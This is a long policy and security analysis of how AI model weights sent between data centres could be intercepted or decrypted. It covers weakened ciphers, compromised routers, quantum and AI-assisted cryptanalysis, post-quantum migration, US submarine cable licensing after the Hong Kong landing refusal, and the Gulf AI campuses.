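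The cipher in this case was weak only because the supplier had made it so. Customers could not easily tell, because the designs were secret and the company, being Swiss, looked neutral. The failure was that customers trusted the supplier. A more recent parallel is TEA1, a secret cipher for police and industrial radios. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue showed that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, short enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key.

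GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, which could inspect the equipment and influence its design. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the government can do this only when a company develops and builds its products in Switzerland. Few AI developers could follow that advice, but they can insist on published ciphers. If a vendor says its inline network encryptor uses AES-256, the buyer can give the device a known key and check that another company's AES software decrypts the result. Crypto AG's customers could not run this check because they had no independent version of its ciphers.

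This test would not have caught the change at Juniper. It confirms that a box encrypts correctly with a given key, but not that the box chooses its own keys unpredictably. The buyer needs the source code to check that, or can avoid relying on the box's keys by generating keys on separate equipment and loading them into it.

### Hackers in the routers and firewalls

Attackers can also take over equipment after a customer has installed it. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries published a joint advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers, including the group that security companies call Salt Typhoon. The hackers had broken into the backbone routers of major telecoms companies around the world. These routers have built-in functions that copy traffic for maintenance, and the hackers used them to collect data, including administrators' passwords.

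A splitter in a landing station or a compromised carrier router yields only encrypted data if the developer has encrypted the traffic first. A break-in at the device that does the encrypting is much worse. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal departments about a day to check their Cisco ASA firewalls, which many organisations use for VPNs. Hackers had exploited previously unknown flaws, and on some older models they had altered the software that starts the device to keep control after a restart or an upgrade. Cisco linked the campaign to a state-sponsored group behind similar attacks in 2024 but did not name the state. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the malware could capture traffic and suppress the firewall's logs.

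A VPN firewall holds the keys and handles the data before encrypting it, so an intruder there can read the data without breaking the encryption. End-to-end encryption between the two storage servers would keep the weights secret, because they would already be encrypted when they reached the firewall.

| Case | What failed | Could a customer have checked? |
|---|---|---|
| VPNs with the common 1024-bit prime | key exchange | yes, the prime's length is in the settings |
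| Juniper's ScreenOS | random numbers | only by examining the code |
| Crypto AG | supplier, which weakened the cipher | hardly, because the cipher was secret |
| Cisco firewalls in 2025 | endpoint | only by inspecting the device for tampering |

No published case involves a state reading traffic by breaking a sound modern bulk cipher such as AES.

### Whether a broken cipher would stay secret

The public record is bound to be missing some kinds of attack. Researchers found the shared prime by scanning the internet and the altered Q by comparing software, and Crypto AG's role became known through a leaked history. Neither scanning nor comparing software would reveal a mathematical break of AES, because an agency could use it on recorded traffic without touching the target. Very few people would need to know about it.

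Agencies have also been far ahead of public research before. The designers of DES, the American cipher standard of the 1970s, knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academic researchers published it only around 1990. The designers had strengthened DES against the attack, but outsiders could not tell that at the time.

Some evidence from inside the NSA suggests that AES was withstanding attack. A document from the Snowden collection, which *Der Spiegel* published in 2014, describes AES as hard to attack and credits the agency with "only a handful of in-house techniques". The agency also recovered VPN keys through the key exchange and collected Google's traffic where Google had removed the encryption, which it would have had much less need to do if it could read AES directly. Still, whoever wrote the document may not have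 known the agency's most closely guarded results, and the document is more than a decade old.

The US government also protects its own top-secret information with AES-256, which would be reckless if the NSA knew of a flaw that a rival might find. The NSA did promote Dual EC, but only someone who knew the secret behind its constants could exploit that weakness. AES leaves much less room for such a secret, because two Belgian cryptographers designed it for an open competition and a published rule determines its constants.

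AI is now changing the public side of this research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude sped up the best known attack on a shortened version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The shortened version scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of the full 10. Claude found the method in about a week for roughly $100,000, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to check it. Claude also halved the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed.

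Neither result helps an eavesdropper on a link between AI sites. The attack on AES requires the attacker to have 2^105 blocks of chosen data encrypted under one key. Sending that much data at 400 gigabits per second would take about 400 trillion years, and the attack would still not break the full cipher. AES-256, the version usually recommended for the most sensitive data, has 14 rounds.

The results make it harder to assume that outsiders would discover a weakness at about the same time as an intelligence service. A state with a better model, or more money to spend on one, could now get ahead within months and keep it secret. HAWK had been through two years of expert review when Claude found its flaw, while AES has had a quarter of a century, so a newer or less studied cipher is a much greater risk. A secret break of AES-256 seems unlikely, though nobody outside the agencies can rule it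 out. A developer who wants protection against one can encrypt the weights twice, using different ciphers on equipment from different suppliers, so that a single secret weakness would not expose them.

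## Recorded traffic and future code-breaking

An eavesdropper who cannot read encrypted traffic today can record the encrypted file and the key exchange that opened the session, then wait for a computer or a mathematical discovery that can break the exchange. Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). No public evidence shows that anyone has recorded AI checkpoints for this purpose, but a passive tap leaves so little trace that this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

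### The cost of a recording

The cost of storing recorded traffic is not an obstacle. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte (TB), a 12 TB training checkpoint costs $240 to store. Keeping two copies for 20 years, with new disks every five years, would cost about $1,900. Updates from a training run like Google's, at 0.84 gigabits per second, would total about 900 TB over 100 days, and one copy would cost about $18,000 to store.

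Encryption forces an eavesdropper to store more, because encrypted data cannot be compressed and can be selected only by address, size and timing. Storing everything sent one way on a 400-gigabit wavelength would cost a state about $31 million a year. That exceeds the budget RAND assigns to a standard state operation, but a top-priority operation could easily afford it.

The recording must also include the key exchange, which takes up only a few kilobytes. If two sites agreed on a key before the eavesdropper started recording, any data recorded before their next exchange are useless.

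### What a quantum computer would break

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1, so a group of them can represent a huge number of inputs at once. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so a useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this for calculations whose results repeat in a regular pattern.

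The Diffie–Hellman exchange has such a pattern. In the opening section's example with the numbers 5 and 23, Virginia sent 8. Dividing 5 to the power *a* times 8 to the power *b* by 23 leaves a remainder of 17 when *a* = 7 and *b* = 0, and also when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The remainder stays the same whenever *b* rises by 1 and *a* falls by 6, because 5 to the sixth power leaves a remainder of 8. That 6 is Virginia's secret, and Shor's algorithm would find it quickly even with numbers hundreds of digits long. Similar patterns would expose elliptic-curve keys and the RSA system, whose security rests on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked account of the attacks on 2048-bit RSA and the P-256 curve, but whether anyone can build the machine to run them is still an open question.

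Perfect forward secrecy does not help here, because Shor's algorithm recovers the temporary secrets from the recording itself.

AES has no pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an AES-256 key. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10²² years. A state with a quantum computer would therefore attack the key exchange rather than the cipher.

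A checkpoint takes only minutes to send, so a single key exchange may protect all of it. Training updates sent between two sites would take more work to decrypt. If the sites ran a new key exchange every hour for 100 days, they would run 2,400, and a machine that needed an hour for each would take 100 days to break them all.

### How large a machine

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a working machine would combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Google's 2025 estimate was under a million, running for less than a week.

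The lowest figures from 2026 assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) proposes qubits made from single atoms, and estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take 19,000 to 26,000 of them and 2048-bit RSA 67,000 to 102,000. The larger machines do more of the work in parallel. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), published in October, uses a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. It estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days for 2048-bit RSA, and at most 30,000 qubits and one hour for a 256-bit curve. In November, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to reduce the calculation itself. Its redesigned circuit needs about 2,500 logical qubits and fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive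 operation.

This fall comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more optimistic assumptions about hardware. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that one kind of error never occurs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that superconducting designs with around 100,000 qubits or fewer need connections between distant qubits that nobody has demonstrated in such devices. One of these designs would also take nearly a month to break a key. Today's machines are still too small and error-prone for any of these attacks, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

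Nobody can turn these estimates into a reliable date, but large organisations have had to choose deadlines. Google's target for its own systems is 2029, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order on quantum-resistant encryption in June 2026, but reports of its terms differ. Otto writes that it moved the federal government's final deadline from 2035 to 2030. According to Matishak and Martin, agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must change the key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and the digital signatures by 2031. Changing the key exchange first suits the threat, because an attacker who breaks it later can read old recordings, while forging a signature later cannot alter a session that has already ended.

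### Attacks found by AI

Better mathematics may also make recorded traffic easier to decrypt, without any new machine. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with less computation (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). One forges digital signatures, and the other factors keys in bulk. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold cut in computation, although a single forgery still takes four billion queries.

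These attacks would not decrypt a recording from a well-configured link. Sites use RSA signatures mainly to prove their identity, so an attacker who forged one might impersonate a site in a later session but would learn nothing about an earlier one. Factoring would expose a recording only if one end had sent the session key encrypted with the other end's RSA key, which the current version of TLS, 1.3, no longer allows. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against DeepMind's attacks. A developer should check old VPN equipment for 1024-bit keys and replace them.

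In September an Anthropic researcher, Stephen Weis, used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit challenge number. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The previous record was 16 days old (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work, or a trillion GPU-years.

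Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected systems. The NSA and two other agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Otto had linked the NSA's warning to papers by Anthropic on a different kind of cryptography, but the companies say the two are unrelated.

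The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, new methods of key exchange and signature that should resist quantum computers. Since those methods do not replace bulk ciphers such as AES, the weaknesses probably lie in today's key exchanges or signatures, not in AES. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A weakness can be far from a practical attack, but if someone developed one of these into an attack that ran on ordinary computers, recorded traffic could become readable years before a large quantum computer exists.

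### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is already late. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old system. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

An organisation that takes *y* years to replace its encryption keeps sending data under the old system during that time. The last file sent this way leaves in year *y* and must stay secret for *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If a machine that can break the old encryption arrives before then, an eavesdropper who recorded the file can read it while it still needs to be secret.

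A developer might send two checkpoints abroad at the end of 2026. One is a commercial product that better models will replace within two years. The other can help its user cause serious harm and will stay dangerous for ten years. The developer might finish the change by mid-2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI intend to do for their own systems, or might take until 2030.

| Checkpoint | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | Machine in 2030 (*z* = 4) | Machine in 2035 (*z* = 9) |
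|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, fast change | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | safe | safe |
| Commercial, slow change | 2 | 4 | 6 | exposed | safe |
| Dangerous, fast change | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | exposed | exposed |
| Dangerous, slow change | 10 | 4 | 14 | exposed | exposed |

A fast change is enough to protect the commercial model. For the dangerous model, *x* alone exceeds *z* in both scenarios, so even an immediate change would not protect transfers that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

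Ten years may be too long for *x*. A state that owns a large quantum computer in 2035 could probably train a much better model than anything from 2026, and might not need to if companies keep publishing the weights of strong models. But a 2026 checkpoint would stay valuable if it had a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons, that governments and developers had kept out of every published model. It might also help an attacker find inputs that defeat the safeguards of the same developer's later models. The value of *z* is also uncertain, because the first agency to build such a computer would have good reason to hide it.

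### New key exchanges and keys delivered by hand

The main post-quantum replacement for Diffie–Hellman is ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024. The computer in Virginia sends a public key to the one in Spain, which uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the Virginia computer can decrypt. The public key is a long list of sums that each multiply known numbers by Virginia's secret numbers and add a small random error. Anyone could work out the secret numbers with school algebra if there were no errors, but combining the sums makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Mathematicians can restate the problem as finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

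Anthropic's papers, published on 30 November, describe a new quantum attack on lattices with the kind of structure ML-KEM uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM with the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether it will ever become practical. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each system can support, because a quantum computer could break older cryptography with far fewer resources.

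The panel also encourages hybrid key exchange, in which both ends run two different methods and mix the resulting secrets into one key, so an eavesdropper must break both. The usual hybrid pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. ML-KEM's highest level adds only about 3 kilobytes to an exchange, which is negligible next to a 2 TB checkpoint. Some people want to drop the elliptic curve for simplicity. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects that this would remove a safeguard that is widely deployed and adds little overhead.

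The usual hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM gives less protection to recordings, however. The elliptic curve guards against a flaw in ML-KEM only until a large quantum computer exists. After that, the secrecy of a recorded checkpoint depends on ML-KEM alone. A checkpoint that must stay secret beyond that point needs a second method, alongside ML-KEM, that quantum computers cannot break either.

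One such method is to deliver keys by hand in advance. A technician carries random keys to both sites, and the equipment mixes one into each session key, so an eavesdropper who breaks the key exchange still lacks one of the inputs needed to compute the session key. IKEv2 has supported this through an extension since 2020. MACsec, the standard Microsoft uses between data centres, can also run on keys installed in advance. Ten years of daily 32-byte keys would take up only 117 kilobytes.

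The keys must be random, since the NSA kept a database of VPN passwords it had already learned. Both ends should also erase each key after use, or someone who breaks into a site later could decrypt years of recorded traffic. A technician who copied the keys while delivering them could also decrypt the traffic, which is a good reason to combine the keys with ML-KEM. The method also scales poorly, because each pair of sites needs its own keys and twenty sites form 190 pairs.

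CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems, calls for AES-256 and for ML-KEM at its highest security level. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Under its original 2022 timetable, the NSA expected VPNs and routers to use only these algorithms by 2030. Matishak and Martin report that new NSA guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. A longer RSA key would only slow a quantum computer somewhat, so this advice makes most sense as protection against ordinary computers.

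These rules do not bind most AI developers, but they influence what equipment makers sell. The NSA also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026). A developer buying an inline network encryptor should therefore check that the supplier can replace the device's key exchange with a software update.

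### How far the links have moved

Web traffic has moved furthest towards post-quantum encryption. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, uses ML-KEM, usually combined with a conventional key exchange, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Nobody appears to publish a comparable figure for traffic between data centres. Google has switched its internal traffic to ML-KEM, but that does not automatically cover a customer's own connection to a foreign partner.

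Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migration several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. This implies that some of their systems still depend on older key exchanges, though they have not said whether those include the links that carry weights. A developer that rents its sites has to ask the cloud company which key exchange protects each link, because "AES-256" in a product description does not specify how the two ends agree on the key.

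None of these changes protects traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Eisele demonstrates this with a file stored a week earlier, which still opens with its original RSA key after the program switches to ML-KEM. A developer can at least keep a list of the checkpoints that crossed a border under an older key exchange, and treat those weights as stolen once someone breaks that key exchange.

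## The Hong Kong landing that the United States refused

A stronger key exchange limits what an eavesdropper can read later. Governments can also try to keep traffic away from the eavesdropper by refusing to let a cable land in a country they distrust. US security agencies took this approach in 2020 with the Pacific Light Cable Network, which Google, Facebook and a Chinese-owned partner were building between Los Angeles and Hong Kong.

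### From Hong Kong to Taiwan and the Philippines

Landing a submarine cable in the United States requires a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, and the partners applied for one in April 2017. Their cable would have been the first to connect the United States and Hong Kong directly, with more capacity than any other between the United States and Asia. The third partner, Pacific Light Data, was a Hong Kong company that changed hands during the project and by 2020 belonged to Dr. Peng Group, China's fourth-largest telecoms provider. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reports that Pacific Light Data owned four of the cable's fibre pairs, and that the 12,800-kilometre cable missed its planned 2018 opening but was mostly laid by June 2020.

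The FCC takes advice on such applications from Team Telecom, a group drawn from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. It worked informally for decades until an executive order made it an official committee in April 2020. By then, Google and Facebook reportedly expected it to oppose the Hong Kong landing and were seeking a smaller licence covering Google's fibres to Taiwan and Facebook's to the Philippines. On 8 April the FCC let Google use the Taiwan segment for six months.

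On 17 June, Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection and the Chinese owners, and approve the other two segments if Google and Facebook first signed security agreements (NTIA, *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant*, 2020). The companies dropped Hong Kong from their plans that August, so the FCC never had to rule on that connection.

Google had accepted provisional terms in April. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they covered notice to the government, access and security, audits, and a wider range of places in Asia where Google hands traffic to other networks. Next TV's *Team Telecom to FCC* reports that Google also promised to deliver traffic as close to its final destination "as is practicable". For example, if data bound for Thailand landed in Taiwan, Google should carry it onward itself where it could, because another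 carrier might send it through Hong Kong. Google and Facebook, by then renamed Meta, signed national security agreements with the government in 2021.

### The case against the landing

Part of Team Telecom's case concerned the companies that would run the cable. Chinese intelligence and cybersecurity laws oblige companies to help the state's intelligence services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network* cites Dr. Peng Group's relationship with those services, doubts about its compliance with US law in earlier acquisitions, and Pacific Light Data's connections to the state-owned carrier China Unicom. The FCC later found that the American subsidiaries of China Unicom and China Telecom were "highly likely to be forced to comply" with Chinese government requests without adequate review by an independent court.

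This argument is about what a company would have to do if the state gave an order, and on that point it is hard to dispute. It does not require evidence that a company has ever spied. The FCC's wording overstates the contrast with friendly countries, since a minister, not a court, signed the warrants behind Britain's Tempora programme.

The agencies also objected to the landing station, which they said would expose American traffic to collection by China. Whoever runs the submarine line terminal equipment there, which converts customers' data into light and back, can copy the data. Google could have installed its own equipment at the Hong Kong end of its fibres, but the building would still have been under Chinese authority. Team Telecom noted that Beijing was removing Hong Kong's autonomy and that China's security services might soon work openly in the city. On 30 June, 13 days after the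 recommendation, Beijing imposed a law that allowed them to do so.

The remaining argument concerned traffic bound for other parts of Asia. Networks tend to choose cheap, fast routes, so a very large, direct cable from California would have drawn this traffic to Hong Kong, where it would have continued on regional cables. Team Telecom believed that the Chinese government wanted the city to be the region's dominant hub for this reason, and warned that several other pending applications for Hong Kong cables would add to the effect.

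AI developers should take this last argument seriously. A checkpoint on its way from California to Singapore could have passed through a Chinese landing station, and a developer that had bought ordinary capacity might never have known. A lease that named the route would have prevented this unless the cable broke and the carrier rerouted the traffic.

### Whether encryption answers the case

Encrypted traffic is largely safe wherever it lands if the developer controls both ends. If servers in California and Singapore encrypt a checkpoint end to end with a sound key exchange, an order to Dr. Peng Group would not help the Chinese government read the file, because the company would never hold the key. The operator of the Hong Kong station could still delay, block or reroute the transfer.

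The reply fails if the checkpoint is going to Hong Kong itself, because someone has to decrypt it there before the model can run. It also depends on when the developer sent the file. If the cable had opened on schedule in 2018, someone at the Hong Kong station could have recorded six years of traffic before NIST standardized ML-KEM. Anyone who later builds a large quantum computer would be able to read nearly all of it. Refusing the landing protected this traffic in a way that the encryption of the time could not. But few model weights from those years are still worth stealing, so the benefit for AI was probably small.

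The agencies were mainly worried about the personal data of millions of Americans. A cable carries traffic from many customers who encrypt well, badly or not at all, and neither its owners nor a regulator can fix weak or missing encryption for them. Refusing a landing makes more sense as a safeguard for this mixed traffic than for one company's carefully protected files.

Still, the agencies did not make that argument in public. The Justice Department's account of the recommendation does not mention encryption. Neither do the passages in which the FCC later justified refusing landings in hostile countries and restricting leases, nor its announcement of the June 2026 vote. The official case establishes that a hostile landing state could copy the traffic, but not how much the state could read, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a particular encrypted link is safe.

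### The 2025 rules

Since 2020, US regulators have been instrumental in cancelling four cables that would have linked the United States with Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). In August 2025 the FCC made this practice a general rule in its first full revision of the cable rules since 2001. Under the order, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the FCC will presume that it should refuse any new cable between the United States and a "foreign adversary country". The order uses the Commerce Department's list of adversaries, which names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, whose inclusion extended the cable rule to Venezuela.

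In 2020 Team Telecom had to make the case against the Hong Kong landing. Under the new rule, the applicant has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the landing would pose no risk to national security, or that its security benefits would substantially outweigh the risks. The FCC can also decide without sending the application to Team Telecom.

The order cites only two applications as precedents, Pacific Light and a proposal to extend the Caribbean cable ARCOS-1 to Cuba. Reuters' count is higher because the order includes only applications filed partly by entities with ties to an adversary country. In the Cuban case, Team Telecom pointed to the Cuban government's tight control of the state telecoms company, ETECSA, and concluded that Americans' traffic on the new segment was "very likely to be compromised". The passage quoted from that recommendation does not mention a regional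 hub.

Similarly, the FCC will normally refuse a cable licence to a company that an adversary owns or controls, and a 10% stake can be enough to meet that test. Cable owners may not sign or extend leases that would let such a company install, own or manage terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. NASCA, a cable industry association, objected that customers who lease capacity usually cannot influence the cable. The FCC sided with Team Telecom, which had warned that an adversary with this kind of access could intercept or misroute traffic.

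The order left existing routes open. The owners of a cable that already lands in an adversary country must file an annual report on its ownership and operations. The FCC also relaxed one requirement, so a company that owns an American landing station but does not control it no longer needs to be a licensee.

### The vote on terminal equipment

The 2025 order left out many of the companies that own terminal equipment. A cable's owner can lease a whole fibre to a customer that installs its own equipment, and that customer needed no licence. The FCC did not know how many such customers there were, so it decided to ask the cable owners before regulating those customers.

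On 25 June 2026 all three commissioners of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to license the owners of terminal equipment on submarine cables. The announcement, FCC (2026), describes this equipment as one of the most vulnerable parts of a cable network. Most owners will not have to apply, because the FCC grants a blanket licence to those that meet its conditions. Companies that an adversary controls are excluded. A developer that leases a submarine fibre and installs its own equipment at the American end, as the best kind of dedicated link requires, would presumably need the same licence.

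The new rules also widen the FCC's ban on equipment, which previously applied to a short list of companies that included Huawei and ZTE. According to The Record's *FCC votes to toughen rules in bid to better protect undersea cables*, the ban now covers equipment from anywhere in China or any other adversary country.

Applicants that meet ten security standards can normally skip Team Telecom's review. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft published three weeks before the vote, lists the standards, which include a ban on connecting to an adversary's cables and rules on leases, physical security and incident reporting. Shepardson (2026), in *US FCC toughens submarine communication cable rules*, expects Google and Meta to benefit. If they meet the standards, the two companies may be able to get cables approved without review by Team Telecom, which opposed their Hong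 Kong landing six years earlier.

AI was one reason for the change. The draft calls submarine cables critical infrastructure for AI and cites a January 2026 letter in which Anthropic warned the FCC of the risks that come with growing demand for bandwidth.

The trade association INCOMPAS (2026) asked the FCC in August to finish collecting information about terminal equipment before adding requirements, and not to make cable owners police the companies that own the equipment. The rules took effect on 25 September 2026, but when the FCC (2026) published them in July, it indefinitely delayed many sections, including amendments to the section that sets out who needs a licence.

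### China's objection

On 5 August 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the FCC of overstretching the concept of national security. It was responding to these rules and to other measures affecting telecoms operators, test laboratories, drones and consumer routers. It announced no retaliation on cables, but it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list.

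A week earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian was asked about reports of American concern over Chinese involvement in cables to and within the Americas. He said that turning cables into a political issue harms market rules and threatens global connections, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. In *New US Regulations Splinter Global Submarine Cable Connectivity* (2026), a commentary for the state-owned Global Times, Miao described the new American rules as deregulation at home and a high fence against others.

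These objections have some merit on equipment and trade, where banning every supplier in a country is a crude measure. They do not rebut the argument about landing stations, because the Chinese government does not dispute that it could order a company in Hong Kong to cooperate. China's strongest reply would be that the best-documented cases of copying at landing stations involve Britain and other partners of the United States, while the American case against Hong Kong rests on China's laws, intentions and record of hacking.

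### What a licence can reach

| Part of the route | What US licensing can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| American landing station and terminal equipment | exclude owners, operators and suppliers tied to adversaries; require reports and security plans | stop a break-in or the theft of keys |
| The cable itself | refuse the owners or the proposed landing points | guard the seabed |
| Foreign landing station | refuse it in advance, or impose conditions on the cable's owner | overrule an order from the local government |
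| Onward networks abroad | ask the owner to carry traffic close to its destination | control the carriers that take over |
| Cables that do not land in the United States | nothing directly | choose their landing points, owners or equipment |

Some conditions apply abroad. The draft of the 2026 rules bars cable owners from using outside service companies that can access the cable from an adversary country, which would cover a contractor managing equipment remotely from China. But the FCC can enforce such conditions only against companies that want to keep an American licence, and a foreign government can order its own carrier to install a splitter without the FCC's permission.

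The list of adversaries is also a poor substitute for a developer's own assessment of who might want its weights. The FCC does not presume against a cable for landing in Britain, even though GCHQ and the NSA copied Google's traffic there. The list also omits Denmark and the Arab Gulf states where developers are now building AI campuses. The FCC has to decide which countries are hostile to the United States, whereas a French or Korean developer might also count the American landing station as a risk.

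Many international transfers do not use a cable that the FCC licenses. A developer sending weights from Spain to Singapore would normally use cables that run through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea and land in several countries where no American licence applies.

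## AI campuses in the Gulf and the route home

Red Sea cables also serve the Gulf states, where American companies are building some of their largest foreign data centres. The biggest planned site is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. A developer that keeps weights there has to send them past several countries and then decrypt them under UAE jurisdiction.

### Stargate UAE in late 2026

The UAE and US presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the Emirati president's website, the Emirati company G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Cisco will provide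 security and network connections. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. The research group Epoch AI found two partly built buildings at the site in November 2025 and projected that they would be running by December 2026, with computing power equal to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A newswire item published by IT Business Net on 17 November 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, still described that capacity as due that year.

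The Iran war, which began in February, has changed the plan for the rest of the campus. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites officials and executives who expect the later phases to become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

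Splitting the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy, but sites that share models or training runs need links between them. Those links would run over Emirati fibre and carry data across the country that might otherwise have stayed on one site.

Whether OpenAI keeps or plans to keep its most advanced weights in Abu Dhabi does not appear to be public. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The site would need a full copy of those models' weights to do this by itself. It could instead run smaller models and pass difficult requests to the United States.

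Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned to speak the local Arabic dialect. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a thief who took this version would get most of the value of the original. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports further agreements in November on energy, investment and public services. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using Nvidia chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so some American weights are probably in the country already.

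If OpenAI uses the campus only to serve users, it sends complete weights to Abu Dhabi at each release. If it also trains models there, it sends checkpoints home. The war makes this return traffic more important, because a company with a site in missile range needs copies elsewhere. Saving a 12 TB checkpoint abroad every six hours would occupy a 400-gigabit wavelength for 16 minutes a day.

### West through Egypt and France

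Abu Dhabi lies inside the Gulf, but most of the intercontinental cables that serve the UAE land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman. A checkpoint from Abu Dhabi would travel about 200 kilometres over land fibre to Fujairah, avoiding the Strait of Hormuz. State investors hold majority stakes in both of the UAE's national carriers, e& and du.

The obvious route from Fujairah to the eastern United States runs through the Red Sea. One cable on this route, according to the research firm TeleGeography's submarine cable map, is AAE-1 (Asia Africa Europe-1), which runs 25,000 kilometres from Hong Kong to Marseille. West of Fujairah, it branches to Oman, Yemen, Djibouti and Saudi Arabia, crosses Egypt by land, then branches to Greece and Italy. Its owners include e&, Omantel, Telecom Egypt and the Chinese state carrier China Unicom.

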